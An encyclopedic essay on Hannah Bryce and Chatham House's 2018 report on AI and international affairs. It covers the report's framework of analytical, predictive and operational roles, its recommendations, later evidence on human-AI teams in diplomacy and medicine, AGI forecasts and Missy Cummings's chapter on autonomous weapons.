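# Hannah Bryce and Chatham House's 2018 report on AI and international affairs

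## Hannah Bryce, Chatham House and how the report came about

Hannah Bryce is a researcher on security policy and a former assistant head of the International Security Department at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. In June 2018 the institute published a study of artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics that she had written with four other people. *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018) examines how AI might affect warfare, the economy and human security (the safety and welfare of people, not of states) over the following 10 to 15 years. Bryce and a colleague, Jacob Parakilas, wrote the introduction and conclusions, and the other three contributors wrote the chapters in between.

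Chatham House is the everyday name of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a charity founded in 1920. The report's copyright page carries a standard statement that the institute "does not express opinions of its own" and that the authors alone are responsible for what they write. Digital Watch's *Chatham House*, a profile by an online observatory of technology policy, nonetheless lists among the institute's "positions" that AI needs clear codes of practice and that governments should invest in AI talent. Both come from the 2018 recommendations, so strictly they are the views of Bryce and Parakilas, who wrote the chapter that sets out the recommendations in full.

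Bryce's department had three lines of work in 2018: cybersecurity; human security, which included arms control, biosecurity, and drugs and organised crime; and weapons and technology, which ranged from nuclear disarmament to drones. AI was not a separate line of work. The department produced the report jointly with the institute's US and the Americas Programme, where Parakilas was deputy head.

### Bryce's work and public views

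According to her author note, Bryce's research covered human security (explosive weapons in particular), women in the military, cybersecurity policy, and the effectiveness of the humanitarian sector, especially the United Nations. She had worked on the secretariat of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, an international panel on how the internet is run, and in June 2018 she was still co-editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Of these, the journal is the closest to AI. On its *About this journal* page, the editors ask for work on autonomous weapons and quantum computing as well as cybercrime and internet governance. Parakilas had a similar background. He had been head of weapons at Action on Armed Violence, a London campaign group, and had studied nuclear weapons and the arms trade. So the two people who framed the report specialised in arms and humanitarian policy and relied on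 others for the engineering.

Bryce left her post sometime between a 2017 article for the BBC, which introduced her as assistant head, and June 2018, when her author note described her as "formerly" in that role. The World Economic Forum's author page for her, *Hannah Bryce*, still shows the old title.

That article, the BBC's *Could more women soldiers make the Army stronger?*, is typical of how she argues when she writes alone. Britain was then opening its last combat roles to women. The Royal Air Force had done so that year, and the Navy and the Army were due to follow in 2018. Bryce complains that people argue about physical strength or equality, and seldom about whether women would make the forces better at fighting and at everything else governments ask of them.

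Bryce argues that armed forces now fight in crowded places and spend much of their time on stabilisation and relief, and that a force with a wider mix of people and skills will cope better with both. In Afghanistan, local women were unlikely to talk to male soldiers, so coalition commanders sent in teams of female soldiers to avoid missing vital information. She points out that Boko Haram and Islamic State also use women, for military advantage rather than out of any belief in equality. She also makes a case based on recruitment. Women made up 10 per cent of Britain's regular forces, the Army was 4,000 people short of its target, and about 30,000 more women than men were expected to start degrees that year.

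Bryce takes the opposing arguments seriously. She quotes Colonel Richard Kemp, who led British forces in Afghanistan in 2003 and thought women would be a "weak link" in the infantry. She concedes that women are less likely to pass the strength and fitness tests and more likely to be injured in roles that involve carrying heavy loads for long periods. She also reports evidence that cohesive mixed units are harder to form, but that training and good leadership can fix this.

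Bryce's argument about recruitment is close to arithmetic and hard to dispute. Her argument about effectiveness is weaker because it rests mostly on the teams in Afghanistan. That example shows why an army needs some women, but not that many more would make it stronger. Bryce seems aware of this, as she ends by allowing that nobody can know the full effect until women serve throughout the military, up to the highest ranks. In the meantime, she wants practical changes, such as part-time service and combat uniforms that fit women.

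Bryce and Parakilas use similar reasoning in the AI report, where they say that AI expertise must not stay within a narrow slice of the population. This point cannot be attributed to Bryce alone, because her views on AI are on record only in the two chapters she wrote with Parakilas (his name comes first on the introduction and hers on the conclusions), and neither chapter shows who wrote what.

Bryce did not write the middle chapters, and her views should not be confused with theirs. On autonomous weapons, she and Parakilas write that moving towards a ban "could be a useful strategy". The warfare chapter's author is more doubtful, and warns that a military ban may not be practical when civilian firms sell much the same technology.

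### Writing and paying for the report

The project was under way by January 2017, when Chatham House published the warfare chapter by itself, "in anticipation of this report". Its author, M. L. "Missy" Cummings, had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and ran a laboratory on humans and autonomous machines at Duke University. In May 2017 the institute also separately published the chapter on human security by Heather Roff, an Oxford researcher who works on the law and ethics of new military technology. Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at *The Economist*, wrote the chapter on the economy. Chatham House published the full report on 14 June 2018.

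The parts therefore differ in age, which matters when reading them because the field was moving so fast. Bryce and Parakilas were still writing a few weeks before publication. They mention the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in April, and the Toronto Declaration of May, in which campaign groups called for protection against discrimination by AI systems. Cummings's text is 17 months older than the finished report. Someone updated it later, since it includes SoftBank's June 2017 agreement to buy the robotics company Boston Dynamics, but it mostly reflects the situation at the start of 2017.

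The core funding came from Chatham House's own Director's Research and Innovation Fund. The research behind two of the chapters had other sponsors. Cummings thanks the US Army and Air Force, the Office of Naval Research, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Roff thanks the government of Canada, the Future of Life Foundation and Google DeepMind, an AI developer. There is no sign that any sponsor influenced a conclusion, but the military funding for some of Cummings's research may be relevant to her argument that the defence industry is losing its best engineers to commercial firms. Cukier was a member of the Chatham House Council. The acknowledgements also include thanks to "many peer reviewers", unnamed, who read some or all of the text.

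The reviewers read a synthesis, for which the five authors collected no new data. The authors describe the job as drawing together "strands of thinking" about AI in a few areas of international affairs, and they say they are not offering specific predictions about particular technologies. That second disclaimer should not count for much, because in the same pages they make the fairly bold prediction that AI, which they judged "somewhat mundane" in 2018, would very likely stay so for the foreseeable future.

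The authors acknowledged leaving out a good deal. They did not cover medicine, public health or law, although they thought AI might transform all three within decades. They also left out disinformation, explaining that public attention turned to AI as a tool for propaganda and election meddling only towards the end of their work, and that they intended to cover the subject in a follow-up. The dates make this explanation plausible, but it is still odd that a study of AI and international politics from the middle of 2018 has almost nothing on elections.

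### Who picked it up

Outside readers at Digital Watch took from the 2017 version of Cummings's chapter its warning about a metaphorical arms race among commercial developers of autonomous systems. They report that as research money and effort move from military to civilian firms, soldiers and the public may come to see such systems as normal, and governments may then spend more on military ones. From the full report they took the two recommendations already mentioned, on talent and codes of practice, and a third calling for more money for humanitarian uses of AI. They also describe the report as covering "military, human, security, and economic perspectives", with a stray comma that splits human security, the subject of Roff's chapter, in two.

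The library of Spain's foreign ministry lists the report by Cummings and colleagues under headings that include international politics and decision-making. A librarian evidently thought diplomats might want it, though the listing doesn't show whether any of them read it.

Academic work on diplomacy is a better test, and there the one clear result is negative. Bjola (2019), in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed what AI could do for foreign ministries. Corneliu Bjola heads a research group on digital diplomacy at Oxford, and he was writing 16 months after the Chatham House report, on very nearly its subject. He does not cite it. He builds on three other studies:

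- DiploFoundation, a training and research body, separated AI as a topic that diplomats negotiate about, AI as a tool that they use, and AI as a force that changes the world they work in.
- A German think tank told foreign ministries to start planning at once, and picked out economic disruption, autonomous weapons and security, and democracy and ethics as the priorities.
- The Center for a New American Security, in Washington, listed concrete uses, such as image recognition to protect embassies and software that spots the misuse of aid money.

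The German list shares two of its three priorities with Chatham House's. Its third is democracy and ethics, rather than Chatham House's human security, and covers much of what Bryce and her co-authors had put off. Bjola's longer working paper of the same title, Bjola (2020), does not cite the Chatham House report either, though its bibliography runs to several pages.

A possible reason is that Bjola wanted to know which embassy tasks a machine could take over. He complains that existing research lacked practical detail, and he examines consular services, crisis management, public diplomacy and negotiation in turn. For negotiation, he discusses an IBM product that answers trade negotiators' questions about existing agreements and customs duties and draws up profiles of the other side. Parakilas and Bryce discuss negotiation only as something AI might one day help with. Their report is aimed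 at ministers and officials who needed a first overview of the subject, and academics may have had less use for it.

Chatham House continued to work on AI. According to Digital Watch, another of its reports, on counterterrorism, defends the use of AI under certain conditions to predict attacks, but finds that governments' current practice endangers privacy and free expression. The old department is now the International Security Programme. Joyce Hakmeh was its deputy director from 2022 to 2025 and has written widely on the risks of emerging technology, according to her Chatham House staff profile. She has also held Bryce's old position as co-editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Chatham House's profile of Marion Messmer, a researcher, lists writing on how emerging technologies are changing the competition between states. Both profiles include AI under emerging technology.

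### AI in 2018, and two definitions

When the report came out, people used AI to navigate, translate text and look for cheap flights. Each system was good at a particular kind of task and of little use outside it. Such systems could find patterns in huge amounts of data faster than any person, but one that had sorted thousands of pictures of cats might fail to recognise a cat whose face was briefly hidden.

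Many of them relied on machine learning. Parakilas and Bryce define this as the part of AI in which people do not write all of a system's programming, and the system "learns" by going through data. They rightly object to using the term for AI in general. Bjola illustrates the difference with two AI systems. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by rules that people had written for it. Google's AlphaZero, which used machine learning, began with only the rules of the game, played at random, improved from there, and went on to beat a world-champion chess program.

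Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do any cognitive task that a human can do. Parakilas and Bryce define it slightly more broadly, to cover any "cognitive or operational task" that now needs human intelligence, which would presumably include driving a lorry as well as planning its route. According to the report's summary, AGI would require advances in hardware, software and our understanding of what thinking is. Parakilas and Bryce expected this to take "decades, or perhaps centuries".

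The first half of that range was an ordinary opinion at the time. In a survey that Bjola cites, machine-learning researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. The second half was more cautious. Because Parakilas and Bryce thought AGI was so far off, they argued that analysts and policymakers could reasonably concentrate on the tasks they might hand to much more limited systems in the near future.

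## Three roles for AI in international politics, and six recommendations

In their introduction to the study by Cummings and colleagues, Parakilas and Bryce set AGI aside and sort more limited systems into three roles in international politics, based on what a government might want them for. For each role, they guess how much it will change and how soon.

In an analytical role, AI searches data for patterns that help people make decisions. Parakilas and Bryce's main example is monitoring an arms control treaty. Reading the output of sensors at nuclear, chemical or biological sites is tedious work that still takes a trained specialist, and boredom would not affect a machine-learning system. The system might raise many false alarms at first, but its accuracy would soon improve as specialists corrected it. Parakilas and Bryce expected modest effects, with fewer people needed for routine work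 and ministers seeing the world a little differently.

In a predictive role, AI forecasts events or the moves of other parties, such as the positions and tactics the other side will bring to a negotiation. Parakilas and Bryce were more cautious about this role. In 2018 such programs were not necessarily more accurate than people, and negotiations are especially hard to forecast because the other parties are also trying to win and may have forecasting software of their own. But if the systems ever became accurate and trusted enough, they expected a "power gap" to open between states that had them and those that did not.

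In an operational role, AI acts in the physical world, for example in driverless lorries and autonomous weapons. The report predicted that these effects would be large but slow to arrive because of regulatory, ethical and engineering obstacles. Driverless lorries could cause political upheaval by eliminating jobs, though they would not change how states deal with one another. An army with autonomous weapons might at first be only slightly more capable than one without.

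They say that in all three roles, governments will adopt AI only where it does at least as well as people at a comparable cost.

### Cases that fit badly

Parakilas and Bryce separate analysis from prediction by purpose, with analysis streamlining current work and prediction concerning possible future events. The treaty monitor is hard to place in either role. A system that reports a reading above the legal limit is analysing data, but one that reports that a plant is probably making nerve agent is inferring something nobody has seen, which is statistically much the same as forecasting. An inspector with a ranked list of likely violators would use it both to judge what has happened and to decide where to look next.

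Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office has a tool for sorting letters to ministers. It assigns each letter a type, predicts what should go in several fields of the case record, and in some cases enters the data itself. It therefore analyses, predicts and acts, although only on a database. Parakilas and Bryce also treat software as operational when they discuss autonomous cyberweapons under that role, although they had introduced it as being about robots.

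A language model that drafts a negotiating text is harder to place among the three roles. It doesn't sort data, make forecasts or move in the physical world. The analytical role covers it only if stretched. A diplomat still decides whether to use the draft, but the draft also supplies the words that everyone else then has to argue about. The framework has no place for AI that writes, which is understandable for 2018, but writing turned out to be one of the main things foreign ministries wanted from AI.

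The three roles work better as a list of uses than as a classification of systems. Even then, the role is a poor guide to the stakes. Maven, the US military's targeting system, looks analytical because it sorts data for human officers, but its output may lead to an air strike.

### AI in foreign ministries in 2025 and 2026

Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, surveyed 39 diplomats and other foreign-policy staff. About 40 per cent used AI tools every day. Twenty-seven used language-processing tools, a category that includes translation, and 21 used tools that generate text. Only four used predictive analytics to assess risks. The sample is small, and because the questionnaire went out by email, AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. If so, predictive analytics is probably even less common among foreign-policy staff in general.

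The largest known example is StateChat, the US State Department's in-house chatbot, which helps American diplomats research and draft cables. They sent an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* reports that StateChat had over 62,000 users in June 2026 and that 98 per cent of US diplomatic posts had adopted it. The Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that paid for it, claims in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that users save an average of two hours a week and that the department will save nearly two million hours in 2026. But two hours a week for 62,000 people comes to more than six million hours a year, far more than the department's total, so either many of them hardly use it or people overestimate the time they save.

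The department has also used StateChat for a task closer to decision-making. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reports that the department told staff in a cable that the chatbot would pick the foreign service officers who sit on the panels that choose whom to promote.

Britain has been more careful, at least officially. In April 2026 Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament that staff routinely used AI for administration, research and filling in standard templates, but not to draft policy advice or legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* describes a narrower tool in the consular service, which receives about 100,000 written enquiries a year on matters such as lost passports. A language model matches these enquiries to replies that officials have already approved.

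The Foreign Office also paid for a test of AI research tools. *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools* (Avis, 2026) reports on a pilot of three kinds of tool across 19 pieces of work for policymakers. The tools showed promise early in a project but were of limited use on complex, multi-part questions, the kind diplomats tend to ask.

Prediction remains mostly an aspiration. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, wants the State Department to build models that simulate negotiations thousands of times. He imagines a model's results showing that a certain mix of concessions, plus a mention of a 1963 treaty, makes a deal 34 per cent more likely. Parakilas and Bryce had already doubted that such forecasts would ever have one clear standard of success. A negotiation also happens only once, so nobody could check the 34 per cent figure.

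Early warning looks more practical. A US diplomat writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recalls that in 2013 local Iraqi and Syrian news outlets were documenting an influx of foreign fighters into Iraq, while Washington assumed that the country was stabilising. Software that translated and combined those reports might have made the warning clearer. In 2021, the diplomat writes, AI-supported analysis found an 800 per cent surge in coordinated disinformation about Afghanistan, but institutional resistance blocked the team's proposed response.

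Governments already worry about a power gap, but in access to AI generally rather than in forecasting. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that in July 2026 the US Secretary of State told diplomats to rebut talk of an American "kill switch" over AI. The talk followed Washington's attempts to control AI companies' models.

### The case for centaurs

Parakilas and Bryce expected governments to give these roles to "centaurs" rather than to machines alone. In a centaur team, a machine works through the data, and a human checks and corrects its work and remains responsible. The US military had already tried such teams.

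They start from the fact that machines and people make different mistakes. In May 2016 a Tesla in self-drive mode hit the side of a lorry at full speed, killing the Tesla's driver. Because of sunlight on the white trailer, the car's sensors could not distinguish it from the sky, and the car neither braked nor gave a warning. A human driver would be unlikely to make that mistake. But software does not drive drunk or fall asleep. A person and a machine working together might therefore catch both kinds of error, and someone would still be answerable for the result.

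The Tesla in the example already had a human supervisor, and investigators held the driver responsible for failing to oversee the car properly. The crash therefore supports the claim that humans and machines make different errors, but counts against the claim that a team of both will catch them. Parakilas and Bryce partly acknowledge this by making the benefits conditional on a well-designed interface between human and machine. They warn that without one "responsibility can slip through the cracks".

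Medical research supports the first premise. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that compared medical professionals' answers with those of five AI models on more than 2,100 short case histories with known diagnoses. In simulations, groups that mixed people and models were the most accurate. Mixing would have helped little if people and models had made the same mistakes. But pooling separate answers differs from asking one person to supervise one machine.

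### Do the teams work?

The best-known test of the second premise is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis compared them using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

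On average, teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results, and the difference between them matters more for Parakilas and Bryce. When the human alone was better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a human made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

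This complicates the case for the centaur. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is very close to what Parakilas and Bryce recommend. They also say that governments will adopt AI only where it performs at least as well as people, but where it performs better, adding a human checker tends to lower accuracy.

Newer evidence supports this finding. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies, this time only on generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the latter comparison. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some entries may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches the earlier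 study's on an almost entirely different set of experiments.

Some of the more careful trials have studied doctors, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In one randomised trial, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI first or used it for a second opinion, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. Another experiment gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice. Their accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

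People who check an AI's work can adopt its errors instead of catching them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake of their own in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make bad switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

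*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6 per cent). Much of this safety came from the model's accuracy rather than the pathologists' vigilance, since the AI made only 120 errors, of which 12 (one in ten) misled a pathologist.

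None of these experiments involved diplomats, and they resemble some diplomatic work more than others. A treaty monitor's work is like a pathologist's because both involve questions with a right answer. Drafting is closer to the creation tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 study, which found a small gain for human-AI teams (*g* = 0.19) that could have been due to chance. Centaurs may therefore suit a speechwriter better than an arms inspector, although Parakilas and Bryce's examples suggest the opposite.

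Instead of having a person check everything, it might help for an organisation to give the person and the AI the parts of the work that each does better. In the 2026 data, teams that split the task did better than those that didn't. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 study found just three experiments that fixed the split in advance, but it is the most promising lead.

The remaining premise, that a human stays accountable, does not depend on accuracy. A democracy may reasonably want a minister to answer for a decision even if a machine would have decided slightly better. In that case, it is fair to compare centaurs with humans alone, whom they do beat. But accountability means little if the person cannot tell when the machine is wrong. Bryce and Parakilas raise this problem in their conclusions, noting that AI's reasoning is largely opaque to policymakers. Centaurs are easier to defend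 as a way to keep someone answerable than as a way to catch mistakes.

### AGI, and talk of extreme risk

Parakilas and Bryce could concentrate on centaurs because they thought AGI was "decades, or perhaps centuries" away. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI would then arrive less than ten years after the report came out, though "Minimal" presumably sets a lower bar than the report's own definition.

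Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, compares several. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) gave a median date of 2050. The panel's definition required AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human.

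So "decades" still has respectable support, if one uses a strict definition and trusts that panel. There is some reason to doubt the panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. If Legg's date slipped by the same factor, it would move to about the start of 2030, still within the 10 to 15 years that Parakilas and Bryce were writing about. An estimate of "centuries" now looks very hard to defend.

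Their second reason for expecting humans to stay in charge was that people resist handing responsibility to machines even when the technology is ready. This has held up better, as the British rule on policy advice suggests, though not everywhere. Slunkin recounts that Kazakhstan's prime minister asked, "So what will we do?" after watching a system write up a cabinet meeting and assign the follow-up tasks.

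Parakilas and Bryce also thought that talk of extreme risk did some harm, because it often "crowds out sober analysis" of how machines will change politics in the near term. Their only evidence was an example, Elon Musk's 2017 warning that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea. Later work supports the claim only weakly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiment does not show whether ministries and funders, the readers Parakilas and Bryce had in mind, behave the same way.

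*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes a related argument, that talk of existential risk distracts from today's harms by feeding hype. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the talk caused the hype and that the hype then drew attention away from those harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the rush of investment and the new fears.

Another reply is that the two kinds of risk need not compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, so work on those harms is partly work on catastrophic risk. Parakilas and Bryce are close to this view, and they object more to the tone of the debate than to its subject. They want analysis with "both near- and far-term goals", and according to the report's summary, managing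 AI well in the near term might help to reduce longer-term risks.

### The six recommendations

Bryce and Parakilas end with six recommendations. Chatham House also published a short web version in *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs*, but credited it to Cummings and Roff (2018).

| Recommendation | Who should act | What one could check |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI expertise across countries and social groups | Governments | Spending on education and on keeping talent at home |
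| Fund AI for humanitarian purposes | Companies, foundations and governments | Money for not-for-profit systems |
| Educate people who are not experts | Not specified | Nothing definite |
| Link public and private developers | Mainly the defence sector | Nothing beyond "openness" |
| Write codes of practice | Engineers and policymakers together | Whether the codes exist |
| Design human–machine interfaces with care | Developers and regulators | "Constant" review, with no standard to meet |

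Only the recommendations on expertise and humanitarian funding specify both an actor and a step that an outsider could test, and neither includes sums or deadlines. The one on codes of practice comes close, but it assigns nobody to start the work. The one on interfaces is probably the best supported by later experiments, but unfortunately it amounts to advice to be careful.

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (Scott, Heumann and Lorenz, 2018), the German think-tank paper that Bjola drew on, gave foreign ministries more specific recommendations than the Chatham House report did. A minister could have checked within a year whether they had been followed. The paper told ministries to have their staff report on AI technologies and markets, and to use the results when assessing regional instability, migration and trade. It also proposed a cycle of testing rival policies, running pilots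 and revising the plan.

On education, Bryce and Parakilas could easily have asked each foreign ministry for the number of people it had trained in AI. The State Department, for example, has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*.

Bryce and Parakilas did give some guidance on codes of practice. They said that regulators should learn from the control of arms and trade but expect AI to be different, and that neither engineers nor policymakers could write the codes alone. Britain now has a limited code. In June 2026 Malhotra told Parliament, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that the government's use of generative AI came under its *AI Playbook*, a set of principles for safe and responsible use. The playbook is for officials who use AI, whereas Bryce and Parakilas also wanted codes that would help share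 the benefits of AI widely.

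## Missy Cummings on automated and autonomous weapons

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, wrote the report's chapter on warfare. She argues that computers cannot yet handle the uncertainty of battle, so weapons that truly make their own decisions are some years off. She thinks the more urgent problem is that the engineers who could build such weapons safely are leaving defence for commercial firms.

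### What counts as autonomous

In Cummings's terms, an automated system follows fixed if-then-else rules and always gives the same output for the same input, unless something breaks. An autonomous system uses probabilities to guess the best course of action from its sensor data, and it may behave differently when given the same input. By this standard, most military drones of the time were automated, even those that could take off, photograph a target and fly home on their own. Remote control also counts as automation, and Cummings compared it to an extension cord in a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council.

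Her definition links having rules written by people with always giving the same output, but a system can have one without the other. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that it adjusts during training. Once engineers freeze the weights, the network will give the same answer for the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, even though nobody wrote a rule for recognising a tank. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because the software picks each word partly at random, and engineers can turn the randomness off.

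In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings states that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even with the same input. This is wrong as a general claim, but her underlying worry is sound, because neural networks are hard to predict even when their outputs are not random. A lorry at noon and the same lorry at dusk look alike to a person but are different inputs to a network, and nobody can list in advance which differences will change its answer.

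A weapon can also select its own victims by following simple rules. A landmine follows only one, exploding when something presses on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes munitions that can complete an attack by themselves once a person has fired them. Some weapons of this kind predate modern machine learning by decades.

The US Defense Department uses a different definition. Under its Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, regardless of how its computer reaches decisions. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by fixed rules can therefore be autonomous under the directive but automated under Cummings's definition. A drone that steers by neural network but waits for an officer to pick the target is autonomous under her definition but not under the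 directive.

The Pentagon's definition is better for deciding who is responsible for a death, while Cummings's is better for deciding how to test a weapon, because an engineer can check written rules one by one but cannot check a trained network that way. Simmons-Edler (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications*, criticizes existing frameworks for not separating weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous weapons, although the newer weapons bring their own risks.

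### From skills to expertise

Cummings explains what computers can and cannot do by dividing reasoning into four levels: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. She adapted them from a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Uncertainty and the advantage of humans over computers both increase with each level. Most of her examples come from flying.

Holding an aircraft steady is a skill. A pilot reads the gauges and corrects the controls within seconds, and an autopilot does the same by measuring the difference between where the aircraft is and where it should be. Computers are excellent at this when they have good sensors.

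When a fire light comes on, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then looks up the procedure in the manual. This is reasoning by rules, and it suits computers because a checklist is already in if-then form. It becomes difficult when several things fail at once or no rule applies. The Global Hawk drone could land itself if it lost contact with its crew, but nobody had shown that it could reason through every situation it might face.

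Cummings illustrates knowledge with US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to a bird strike after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport in 2009. No rule quite fitted the situation, so Captain Chesley Sullenberger had to imagine how each option would play out, and he chose to land on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. According to Cummings, no autopilot could have done what he did, either then or when her chapter came out.

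Cummings put the decision to release a weapon in her top category, expertise, because it takes quick judgement and intuition. A drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, as many missiles already do. But it could not confirm from live video that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She thought identifying a specific lorry carrying specific people was far harder for a computer than distinguishing a car from a bicycle at close range, which driverless cars still sometimes got wrong.

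The ladder explains well why tasks get harder for computers, but it is much less convincing as evidence that humans do well at the top. Sullenberger was an outstanding pilot, and his landing is famous because it was so unusual. Cummings's 2025 paper includes a harder case for that claim. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign outside, in English, identifying it as a baby milk factory. The Americans said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. Human experts made that decision and may have got it wrong. People and machines may both do badly under extreme uncertainty, and Cummings does not compare how often each fails.

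### The 10 million images

Cummings calls machine learning "brittle", meaning it performs badly in situations its designers did not anticipate. Her main evidence is a widely publicised program that correctly named the object in a picture only 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing from 22,000 categories. Other programs were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time with 1,000 categories. She adds that both studies needed 10 million labelled images, whereas people learn from far fewer examples.

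The 15.8 per cent comes from Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They wanted to see what a network could learn from images without labels, so they took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network on them for three days, using 1,000 machines. One unit in the network learned to respond to faces. It could tell them from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "no face" every time. Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

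Le and colleagues used labels only later, when they added a classifier to the network and adjusted the whole system using labelled pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. The resulting network reached 15.8 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for a network that skipped the unlabelled stage.

The score was also better than it sounds. Random guessing would have been right less than 0.005 per cent of the time, and the previous best result was 9.3 per cent. The score was already old when Cummings used it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, a 2014 paper by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, had compared the accuracy of the best vision software with that of humans.

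Cummings could have found better support in the same paper. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which other software had detected a face, their face detector's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, about the same as a simple filter's. The network was poor at recognising things missing from its training images, which is what she means by brittle. Parakilas and Bryce also cite the paper for their remark about the cat with the hidden face, which is odd because the paper's tests involved shifting, resizing and turning faces, and the detector performed well.

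### Money, engineers and dependence

Cummings's second argument starts from spending on research and development. Between 2014 and 2016, aerospace and defence companies worldwide spent about 15 per cent as much on it as the information and communication sector did. The car industry spent three times as much as defence. Little of the defence money went to autonomy, partly because air forces preferred crewed aircraft. An F-22 fighter cost $68,362 an hour to fly and a Predator drone cost $3,679, yet the US Air Force was considering building more F-22s. The Navy developed its X-47 as an autonomous fighter-bomber but, after successful trials at sea, decided to use it as a tanker.

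Engineers moved to the companies with the most money. Uber hired 40 roboticists from one Carnegie Mellon University centre in 2015, and General Motors paid more than $1 billion for the driverless car start-up Cruise a year later. Cummings expected armies to end up with unsafe, inadequately tested systems or to have to lease AI from Google, Amazon or Facebook.

The 15 per cent figure is a crude measure because it compares the two sectors' total research spending, much of which had nothing to do with autonomous machines. Her 2025 paper makes a more useful comparison, of how many years of military research each technology had behind it. Military drones had 30 years before the Predator entered service in 1995, driverless cars had four, and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) had none. Cummings thinks this matters because the armed forces used to pay for the slow testing that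 reveals how a technology fails.

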